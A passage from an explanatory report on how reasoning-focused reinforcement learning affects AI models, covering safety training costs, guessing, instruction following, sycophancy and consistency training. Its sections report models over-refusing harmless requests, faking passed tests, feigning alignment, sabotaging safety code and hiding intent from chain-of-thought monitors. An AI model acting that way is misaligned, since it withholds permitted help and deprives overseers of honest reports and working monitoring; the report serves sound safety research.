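| | Imitation, R2D-R1 | 41% | 39.6% | 46.5% |
| | Imitation, STAR-1 | 59% | 46.9% | 47.5% |
| | Reinforcement learning | 66% | 49.5% | 49.7% |
| Qwen3, 8B | None | 40% | 74.2% | 59.5% |
| | Imitation, SafeChain | 29% | 67.6% | 57.0% |
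| | Imitation, R2D-R1 | 43% | 60.1% | 51.8% |
| | Imitation, STAR-1 | 51% | 74.7% | 59.8% |
| | Reinforcement learning | 58% | 75.2% | 58.3% |

How much safety training reduced reasoning ability varied greatly with the training data. R2D-R1 lowered the Qwen model's AIME score by 14 points, while STAR-1 did not lower it. SafeChain made the same model worse at reasoning and less safe. Reinforcement learning produced the most refusals in both models with almost no loss in reasoning. The tests did not include harmless requests, so some of the extra refusals may reflect general caution.

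Jia, Baracaldo and Liu suggest that imitation makes a model explore less. On AIME problems, the distilled model predicted the text after words such as "wait" and "hmm" with more certainty when it had learned by imitation. But they measured this in the STAR-1 version, which had lost no accuracy on AIME, so the result does not explain the losses elsewhere in the table.

Jia, Baracaldo and Liu found that reinforcement learning did less collateral damage than imitation even with a learned preference reward, which is not verifiable. This casts doubt on Cho and colleagues' explanation that refusals were preserved because the reward was verifiable. The difference may instead come from the training text. In reinforcement learning, the policy learns from responses it already tends to write, while imitation trains it to write like another model.

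SAVeR², published in November 2026, tries to remove the tax by changing the update itself. It trains on safety prompts and reasoning prompts together and computes a gradient for each, g_safe and g_reason. If the two conflict, it removes the part of the safety gradient that would lower the reasoning reward:

g_safe − (g_safe · g_reason / ‖g_reason‖²) × g_reason

In the two-weight example from the previous section, let the reasoning gradient be (1, 0) and the safety gradient (−0.5, 1). The corrected safety gradient is (0, 1), so a small step along it leaves the reasoning reward unchanged. If the conflict is severe, little of the safety gradient remains, so the method also favours reasoning prompts whose gradients conflict least with the safety gradient.

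Sun and colleagues say that this effectively eliminates the tax. Average scores for mathematics, code and knowledge rose by 1.5 points in their 1.5-billion-parameter model and 0.5 points in their 14-billion one, but fell by 0.7 points in their 7-billion one. The 7-billion-parameter model's score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, fell from 39.8% to 33.7%. That drop is a tax by the paper's own definition, though most of it doesn't show in the average. The gradient correction appears to help modestly. Without it, the model scored 32.5% instead of 33.7% on LiveCodeBench, and 90.6% instead of 93.1% on a mathematics test.

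The model also became less helpful. Before training, it refused 4.7% of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The version in the main comparison refused 47.7%. Adding rewards for answering harmless requests reduced this to 22.3%, with a small loss of safety. Tests that cover only mathematics, code and knowledge would not detect this loss of helpfulness.

### Guessing instead of admitting ignorance

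An answer checker gives "I don't know" the same reward as a wrong answer. Suppose a policy guesses in four of its eight responses to a question, declines to answer in the other four, and gets one guess right. Under the GRPO formula, the right guess has an advantage of +2.65 and every other response has an advantage of −0.38. The average advantage is +0.38 for guessing and −0.38 for declining, even though three of the four guesses were wrong.

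Tu and colleagues compared ordinary instruction-following models with reasoning models on factual questions. The table shows how many questions each model left unanswered and its accuracy on the questions that all the models in its family attempted. *Expected calibration error* is the average gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right, so lower is better.

| Family | Model | Not answered | Accuracy on shared questions | Calibration error |
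|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 14B | Instruction-tuned | 1,136 | 12.5% | 0.598 |
| | Imitation of DeepSeek-R1 | 102 | 10.5% | 0.692 |
| | Reinforcement learning | 103 | 10.0% | 0.684 |
| Qwen2.5, 32B | Instruction-tuned | 2,492 | 17.4% | 0.591 |
| | Imitation of DeepSeek-R1 | 76 | 17.5% | 0.640 |
| | Reinforcement learning | 63 | 17.1% | 0.600 |
| DeepSeek | V3 | 480 | 27.5% | 0.496 |
| | R1 | 81 | 34.6% | 0.317 |

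The reasoning models nearly stopped leaving questions unanswered. Those in the Qwen families had no more knowledge than before, so most of their additional answers were wrong. DeepSeek-R1 was more accurate and better calibrated than V3, but Tu and colleagues describe its accuracy on the newly attempted questions as modest.

The reward formula gives models an incentive to guess, but the comparisons in the table do not show how much of the change this incentive caused. Models trained only to imitate DeepSeek-R1 attempted as many questions as those trained by reinforcement learning, and DeepSeek-R1 was also trained with preference rewards. The count of unanswered questions includes every response from which a program could not extract an answer, so it may include some that were only badly formatted.

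The simplest way to discourage guessing is to penalise wrong answers. If a right answer earns 1, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −c, guessing has a higher expected reward than declining only when the chance of being right exceeds c / (1 + c). That threshold is 50% when c is 1 and 75% when c is 3. A developer has to choose a single threshold for all uses of the model, although a wrong guess does more harm in medicine than in a quiz.

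A more flexible repair is to make the policy state its confidence and reward it for being calibrated. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) uses

reward = correct − (q − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 or 0 and q is the stated confidence, between 0 and 1. If the true chance of being right is p, the average reward is highest when q equals p, and it is then p². A policy with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.04 on average if it states a confidence of 0.2, and −0.45 if it states 0.9. The self-assessment reward in DeepSeekMath-V2, which does not square the difference, gives no such reason to express doubt. Because p² increases with p, the policy still does best by giving its most likely answer. In the paper's experiments, ordinary answer rewards made calibration worse, while this reward improved it without reducing accuracy.

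Even a perfectly calibrated policy would rarely decline to answer under the squared reward, because a doubtful answer given with low confidence still earns slightly more reward than no answer. An application can use the stated confidence to decide when to withhold an answer. Like other rewards based on the final answer, this one does not penalize invalid reasoning steps.

The correct answer to some logic problems in ProverQA is "uncertain" because the premises don't settle the question. A policy trained on these problems is rewarded for recognising what the premises leave open, but this may not teach it to recognise the limits of its own knowledge, which is a different skill.

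### Losses in following instructions

Tu and colleagues cite several studies in which reasoning training made models worse at following instructions, especially in long responses. The longer a model reasons, the less reliably it seems to keep to a requested format or limit.

One possible explanation for losses in instruction following is that the reward lacked a term for instructions. If a user asks for a solution in under 100 words, an answer checker rewards a correct 1,000-word solution as much as one that meets the limit. DeepSeek-R1's language reward fills a gap of this kind. Tu and colleagues recommend that developers either add a reward for instructions or format, or test for these losses separately.

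Adding a reward for instruction following works, but the benefit can be narrow. Tu and colleagues cite IFBench, a test with 58 kinds of constraint not seen in training, which showed that models tend to overfit to the few constraints developers usually check. Training on verifiable rewards for instruction following still improved performance on unfamiliar constraints. Mathematics training need not undo such gains. In the CARE-RL experiment, instruction scores finished well above their starting level even when mathematics training came last.

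Small reported losses in instruction following may also reflect differences in measurement. When Tu and colleagues retested published reasoning models under standard conditions, two models' AIME 2024 scores differed from the published ones by 7.9 and 6.1 points. Differences in prompts, numbers of attempts and ways of averaging can produce such gaps. These are accuracy scores, but tests of instruction following depend on many of the same choices, so a loss of a few points may disappear under matched conditions. Even a real loss may come from long reasoning in general, since Tu and colleagues report similar patterns after imitation training.

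### From cheating on tests to wider misbehaviour

A reward that a policy can exploit may change more than the policy's performance on the task. Anthropic's November 2025 paper *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* examines what else a model learns when it learns to cheat. The researchers gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, either in additional training documents or in the prompt. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's production runs that they knew were vulnerable to cheating. One cheat was to end the program early with a signal that made the tests appear to have passed.

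The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected, but it also began to misbehave in ways that no reward had encouraged. It pretended to share its developers' aims, cooperated with malicious users and, in 12% of trials on one test, tried to sabotage code meant for safety research. Ordinary safety training on chat prompts made the model behave well in chat, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent.

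Preventing the cheating helped, as did using more varied prompts in safety training. A third measure that helped was *inoculation prompting*, which told the model during training that cheating was acceptable. The model still cheated, but its wider misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. A plausible explanation is that cheating against instructions teaches a model to act like a rule-breaker, whereas cheating with permission does not. If so, the harm from rewarding a behaviour depends partly on what else that behaviour implies about the model.

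The study concerned coding tests, so it does not establish that a policy that learns to submit fake Lean proofs, as Meituan's prover did, would become untrustworthy elsewhere. But it gives developers a reason to fix an exploitable checker early, even if the task itself is harmless.

Researchers have since looked for a related trait, *reward-seeking*, in which a model tries to please whatever grades it instead of doing the intended task. A model can earn high rewards either way, so researchers cannot tell from its scores which it has learned. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, cite a game-playing agent that learned to run right instead of seeking a coin, because the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. To separate the two motives in language models, their test, developed at OpenAI and Apollo Research, trains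 a model on artificial documents that describe what its grader likes and what another authority, such as the user or the law, likes. They then check whose wishes the model follows, and repeat this at different stages of training on verifiable rewards.

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026), a small replication, applied the test to Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after training on verifiable rewards. It did not find the effect reported in the original study, so training on answers does not seem to produce reward-seeking in every model. The replication was a course project on one model family, and is weak evidence about frontier models with much longer training.

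### Scoring private reasoning

Many reasoning models write a long private *chain of thought* before their visible answer. Scoring this text can make it less informative to overseers, because the model may learn to write what scores well without changing its behaviour. OpenAI found that monitoring the reasoning exposed models that were subverting coding tests, deceiving users or giving up on hard problems. Penalising these "bad thoughts" did not stop most of the misbehaviour and taught models to hide their intent. OpenAI therefore recommends against strong optimisation pressure on the chain of thought until researchers find a way to avoid this effect.

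Both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that they had nevertheless scored private reasoning by accident.

| Models | Share affected | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 | About 8% of training episodes | A technical error that went unnoticed across several models |
| Anthropic: Opus 4.6, earlier incident | Less than 0.01%, near the end of training | A separate technical error |
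| OpenAI: GPT-5.4 Thinking | 1.5% of rollouts | Some graders could read the private reasoning |

The percentages measure graders' exposure to the reasoning, not the resulting harm. A grader's score may not depend on the reasoning it sees, so the larger share did not necessarily have the larger effect.

Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* mainly criticizes how Anthropic manages training. It argues that inspecting 100 random inputs to the reward function would probably have caught the larger error. If 8% of inputs are faulty, the chance that 100 random ones include none is about 1 in 4,000. The same inspection would almost certainly have missed the smaller error. Redwood estimated that a reliable process for catching such faults would have taken one person about two weeks. It also noted that Anthropic did not rely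 heavily on private reasoning for its safety claims at the time.

OpenAI found its own error after building a system to detect this kind of scoring automatically. It then checked for damage and found that access to the private reasoning had no measurable effect on the graders' scores, and that a general measure of how well overseers can monitor the model stayed about constant during the affected training. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with OpenAI that serious damage is unlikely. According to the review, the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the news would otherwise have caused.

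The remaining concern is that the scoring could suppress rare statements. If a model mentioned a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected rollouts, and the grader marked it down each time, this would happen in 15 of every million rollouts overall. A large training run might still teach the model to stop mentioning the wish, and neither of OpenAI's checks would detect the change. The review estimates a roughly 3% chance that the scoring suppressed such evidence. The model would probably still reveal a harmful plan in its reasoning while carrying it out, so monitoring could still work even if developers had lost an early warning.

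Process rewards raise the same problem because a step judge has to read the steps. SAVeR² goes further and directly rewards private reasoning for containing a safety assessment and no malicious content. Its tests show that the reasoning looks much safer after training, but they cannot show whether it has become less reliable for predicting what the model will do. Even a judge that scores only validity could give a low score to a stated bad intention, such as "I'll hard-code the expected output", because it does not follow from the problem.

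Developers can reduce this pressure by scoring only what the policy writes for others to read, as PROOF-R1's step rewards and DeepSeek-R1's helpfulness model do. Redwood cautions that training on visible output can also change how a model writes in private, and thinks this may matter more than the small amount of accidental scoring.

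## Effects of rewarding argument quality and consistency

Moral and political questions usually have no answer key for a checker to use and no universally accepted premises for a solver to start from. A developer might instead reward something easier to measure, such as how well a response argues or whether the model gives the same verdict when the options are swapped, in the hope that a model that argues well will also judge well. The evidence, which comes mostly from small models, suggests that this can make a model more decisive and consistent without making it any less willing to accept what the user tells it.

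### Valid arguments from a user's premises

Suppose two former flatmates, Sam and Alex, separately ask a model about Alex's deposit. Both accept that Sam may keep the deposit if Alex broke their agreement and must return it otherwise.

| | Sam's account | Alex's account |
|---|---|---|
| Stated fact | Alex broke the agreement | Alex kept the agreement |
| Conclusion | Sam may keep the deposit | Sam must return the deposit |

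Both arguments are valid, so a solver would find no counterexample to either. But the stated facts contradict each other, so one argument has a false premise and is unsound. A model that always accepts the user's stated facts would receive the full validity score in both conversations.

A consistency test can also miss the problem. If Sam asks whether to keep the deposit or return it, then asks again with the options swapped, a model that answers "keep it" both times is consistent. Only comparing Sam's conversation with Alex's shows that the model sides with whoever is asking. A model that always sided against the person asking would still pass that comparison.

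False conclusions are easier to catch than false premises, because any proof of a false theorem must contain an invalid step or a false claim, which a good proof checker could find. *BrokenMath* (Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2025) altered 501 competition problems to make false theorems and asked models to prove them. GPT-5 produced a "proof" for 28.5% of them, Gemini 3 Pro for 33.1% and DeepSeek-V3.1 for 70.1%. On problems that called for a proof, GPT-5's rate was 20.8% when it could solve the original problem and 47.2% when it could not. These models date from 2025, and *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes a newer test built from research claims that later papers refuted. A reliable logic reward would penalise all such proofs, but not the argument built on a false account of the deposit dispute.

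### Google DeepMind's moral argument experiment

De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, tested whether rewarding good moral arguments improves moral judgement. The Google DeepMind team used a 31-billion-parameter Gemma model to extract 185 dilemmas from four nineteenth-century novels, including *Les Misérables* and *Pride and Prejudice*. The model also wrote each situation P and its two competing duties, D₁ and D₂, as logical formulas. The team kept the 156 dilemmas for which a solver confirmed that

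P ∧ D₁ is satisfiable, P ∧ D₂ is satisfiable, and P ∧ D₁ ∧ D₂ is unsatisfiable

This means that a person could fulfil either duty but not both, which rules out easy compromises. As with other formal checks, the translation into formulas can go wrong. In the extraction prompt's own example, a man steals bread for a starving child. The premises already state that he stole the bread, which contradicts the duty not to steal, so the example would fail the check. The formulas also cannot express that one duty outweighs another, so the solver was not used to judge how the policy resolved a dilemma.

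The policy was a Gemma model with about 4 billion parameters. It argued each dilemma from five ethical theories, such as utilitarianism and Kantian ethics, which made 780 prompts. For each prompt it wrote eight answers, then acted as its own judge and compared all 28 pairs in both orders. The judging instructions listed 15 criteria, including whether the premises deserve belief and whether the argument rebuts likely objections. If the preferred answer changed with the order, the comparison counted as a tie. The team then estimated a strength s for each answer from

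P(answer i beats answer j) = e^(sᵢ) / (e^(sᵢ) + ν × e^(sⱼ))

where ν is greater than 1 to leave room for ties. With ν at 1.5, for example, two equally strong answers would each win 40% of the time and tie 20% of the time. An answer's reward was its strength minus a penalty for length, and its advantage was that reward minus the average for the other seven answers. The updates from this reward applied only to the visible answers and not to the private reasoning.

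The judge was reasonably accurate but inconsistent. On 15,000 pairs of human-written arguments, it chose the same argument in both orders about two-thirds of the time, and people also preferred that argument in 78.5% of those cases. It did worse when people had only a slight preference.

The team then tested the policy on three benchmarks it had not trained on. MoralChoice presents moral dilemmas with two options. ELEPHANT uses posts from people seeking advice and includes conflicts retold from the other party's side. In MORABLES, the policy picks the moral of a fable from five choices.

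| Measure | Benchmark | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict reverses when the options swap places (ambiguous dilemmas) | MoralChoice | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Advice is indirect | ELEPHANT | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Model sides with the narrator in both versions of a conflict | ELEPHANT | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Model accepts the user's framing | ELEPHANT | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Model picks the right moral | MORABLES | 56.5% | 53.4% |

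Training made the policy more direct and halved its reversals, but it still behaved like the model in the deposit dispute almost as often as before. It also wrote "must" and "should" more often and "because" less often. The reward favoured words such as "must" more than any other stylistic feature the team measured.

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues use "validity" to mean sound judgement, which requires a verdict to withstand the user's premises and match the accepted moral. They did not measure deductive validity. They also used a model's rating of argument quality as the reward, so the experiment provides only indirect evidence about rewards that check whether reasoning steps follow logically.

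De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a policy rewarded for verdicts learns to reach one, and that the easiest way to do so is to accept the premise already in the prompt. They have not tested this explanation, but their training set-up makes it plausible. Each prompt contained a story presented as fact and an instruction to resolve it. Little in the prompt would therefore have led the judge to mark an answer down for accepting the story, even though the judge's criteria covered the premises.

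Consistency is also easy to get without training. Putting four carefully chosen examples in the original model's prompt reduced reversals to 2.1% and siding with the narrator to 26.8%, but raised acceptance of the user's framing to 29.0%. Four random examples reduced reversals to 4.3% but raised acceptance of the framing to 81.4%, so a low reversal rate is poor evidence of good judgement.

The policy became less consistent as a judge of human arguments, despite the gain in consistency in its other role. It reversed its preference in 38.5% of pairs after training, up from 29.9% before.

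Models trained in two variants of the experiment kept most of the gain in consistency, but they sided with the narrator more often than the model from the main version did. The difference was 4.6 points for the variant that used artificial dilemmas instead of literary ones, and 3.7 points for the variant that trained the private reasoning as well as the answers.

The evidence that training failed to bring improvement is stronger than the evidence that it caused harm. It is hard to tell how much framing acceptance rose, because the policy graded its own replies on this measure. When a larger Gemma model regraded them, acceptance rose from 54.3% of replies before training to 58.6% after. Both sets of grades show an increase, but they differ on how common the behaviour is. The fall on fables is small, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 4.8 points, and the team trained one small model once in each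 condition.

### Training a model to agree with itself

*Consistency training* teaches a model to respond similarly when the prompt or the sampling method changes. It usually takes its targets from the model's own outputs, so it needs no answer key. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested seven such methods at the UK AI Security Institute on 108 models they had trained to misbehave.

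Two of the methods use a pair of prompts, one neutral and one with an added cue, such as a user's wrong answer. Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) trains the model to answer both prompts as it answers the neutral one. Activation consistency training (ACT) instead makes the model's internal activations on the two prompts more similar. The table shows how often a run reduced the rate of misbehaviour, and the average change in that rate for BCT and ACT.

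| Misbehaviour | Runs in which it fell | Change with BCT (points) | Change with ACT (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 63% | −48.5 | −55.2 |
| Broad misbehaviour learned from a narrow bad task | 72% | −17.5 | −17.2 |
| Sycophancy | 25% | +10.0 | +18.8 |

Africa and Mani's explanation is that reward hacking is brittle while sycophancy is coherent. A simplified method that keeps only a model's most common response illustrates the difference. If a model agrees with a mistaken user in 60% of its responses, always in the same way, and corrects the user in the other 40%, the method would keep the agreement. Suppose another model solves a task honestly in 40% of its responses and cheats in the other 60%, using six tricks equally often. Each trick appears in only 10% of responses, so the method would keep the honest solution.

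Their measurements fit this account. The responses of an 8-billion-parameter and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to the same prompts differed about ten times as much on reward hacking as on sycophancy. The sycophantic responses followed a fixed template of validation and praise, whereas the hacks varied widely.

As a control, Africa and Mani trained each model on one of its own responses to each prompt, without selection or revision. Reward hacking fell by 7.1 points and sycophancy by 0.7. Sycophancy rose by 4.2 points when they trained each model on its most confident responses instead, and by 7.8 when they trained it on its revised drafts. Training on self-written text may therefore be enough to reduce reward hacking, while selection or revision may increase sycophancy. It is unclear how selection would do this, because the scores used for selection mostly had little relation to whether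 a response was misaligned.

The rise in sycophancy also depends on the starting model. These models had learned to confirm users' answers to arithmetic problems, and often confirmed wrong ones, so their outputs were often sycophantic already. Africa and Mani note that earlier experiments on ordinary models used BCT and ACT to reinforce answers that were usually not sycophantic. In their tests, consistency training raised sycophancy by 19.8 points in base Llama models but left it almost unchanged in the instruction-tuned versions.

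### Ignoring good advice along with bad

Consistency training can make an ordinary model less sycophantic but also less likely to follow useful advice. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) trained two small instruction-tuned models with BCT, ACT and two related methods. The models answered multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as "I believe the answer is B".

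All four methods made the models follow wrong hints less often, but they reduced the influence of correct hints by about as much. The clearest comparison uses questions that a model got wrong without a hint, with the hint placed before the answer options. Before training, the models followed both correct and wrong hints on more than half of these questions. Depending on the method and model, the drop for correct hints ranged from 2 points smaller than the drop for wrong hints to 7 points larger.

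Ignoring the hint is the simplest way to give the same answer with and without it. It was also reasonable for a model to learn this from the training data, because only 239 of 1,213 hints (about 20%) were correct, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

The models seem to have learned to discount a familiar pattern in the prompt. Training always placed the hint before the question, and the effect was much weaker when the hint came after the answer options. When the hint was at the very end of the prompt, ACT and a method that matches attention patterns reduced how often the models followed wrong hints by less than a tenth.

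Gupta and colleagues also tried BCT targets that depended on whether the hint was right. This mostly weakened the effect of the training, so the models lost less of the benefit of correct hints but also resisted wrong ones less. A better approach may be to reward right answers while making hints correct half the time. Gupta and colleagues cite an experiment that did this, and its models still performed well when the hint was right. But this approach needs an answer key, which moral questions lack.

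### Written reasoning and sycophancy

If reasoning alone made models resist mistaken users, a logic reward might reduce sycophancy as a side effect. In *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared direct answers with answers that followed written reasoning. For questions that a model had answered correctly without a suggestion, the table shows how often it switched to a wrong answer suggested by the user or a "Stanford professor".

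| Model | User, direct answer | User, with reasoning | Professor, direct answer | Professor, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 38.3% | 8.2% | 83.9% | 20.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 32.1% | 23.9% | 77.3% | 44.2% |
| o3-mini | 5.5% | 1.3% | 21.8% | 11.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.1% | 17.2% | 16.0% | 25.1% |

Reasoning helped every model they tested except Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which switched more often. All of these models are now old.

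When a model still gave in, its reasoning often hid this. On questions with a right answer, the reasoning most commonly supported another answer, or none, and then switched abruptly to the suggested one. Less often, the model miscalculated or invented facts to reach it. A step checker could catch many of these faults. On subjective questions, the model usually gave a one-sided argument that listed the advantages of the suggested option and left out its drawbacks. Every statement in such an argument may be true and every inference valid, in which case a step checker has nothing to penalise. A judge of the whole argument could notice the omission, but even though the DeepMind judge's criteria included rebutting objections, the policy it trained still accepted users' framing more often.

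In later studies, reasoning protected models less against sycophancy. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) added wrong suggestions to probability problems. Suggestions that came with a model-written justification reduced performance by 34% on average, compared with 11% and 7% for two other kinds of suggestion, and having the tested models write out their reasoning gave no clear advantage. A justification may do more damage because it supplies premises for the model to reason from. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) found that reasoning models gave way under pressure as much as other models did. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) tested models that handle both images and text, and found only a weak and inconsistent link between the length of the reasoning and sycophancy in the answer.

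What the model already knows may explain some of these differences. Feng and colleagues found that reasoning protected correct initial answers better than incorrect ones. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) tested three Chinese models with and without reasoning. When the user stated a false belief, correct answers were less likely to become uncertain with reasoning, but initially uncertain answers were more likely to change to match the false belief. With reasoning, Qwen made this change in 56.1% of initially uncertain cases. A model that cannot work out the answer may use its reasoning to argue for the user's belief.

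Direct evidence on answer rewards is scarce. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy at successive training stages of open models, two of which finished training with reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards.

| Measure of sycophancy | OLMo 3 (7B), before and after | Tülu 3 (8B), before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the user's opinion | 81.8% → 93.5% | 92.0% → 93.5% |
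| Abandons a correct answer under pushback | 63.8% → 67.9% | 45.1% → 45.7% |
| Flatters or avoids challenging the user | 87.9% → 86.8% | 73.7% → 74.0% |

The final stage did not noticeably reduce sycophancy in either model, and OLMo 3 became much more likely to agree with users' opinions. Tülu 3 had little room to rise on that measure. Yang and colleagues found that most of the sycophancy was already present before preference training, so preference rewards are probably not its main source in these models. The opinion questions concern politics, philosophy and language research, which usually have no right answer for a checker to reward, so the rise in OLMo 3 was probably a side effect of training on other tasks.
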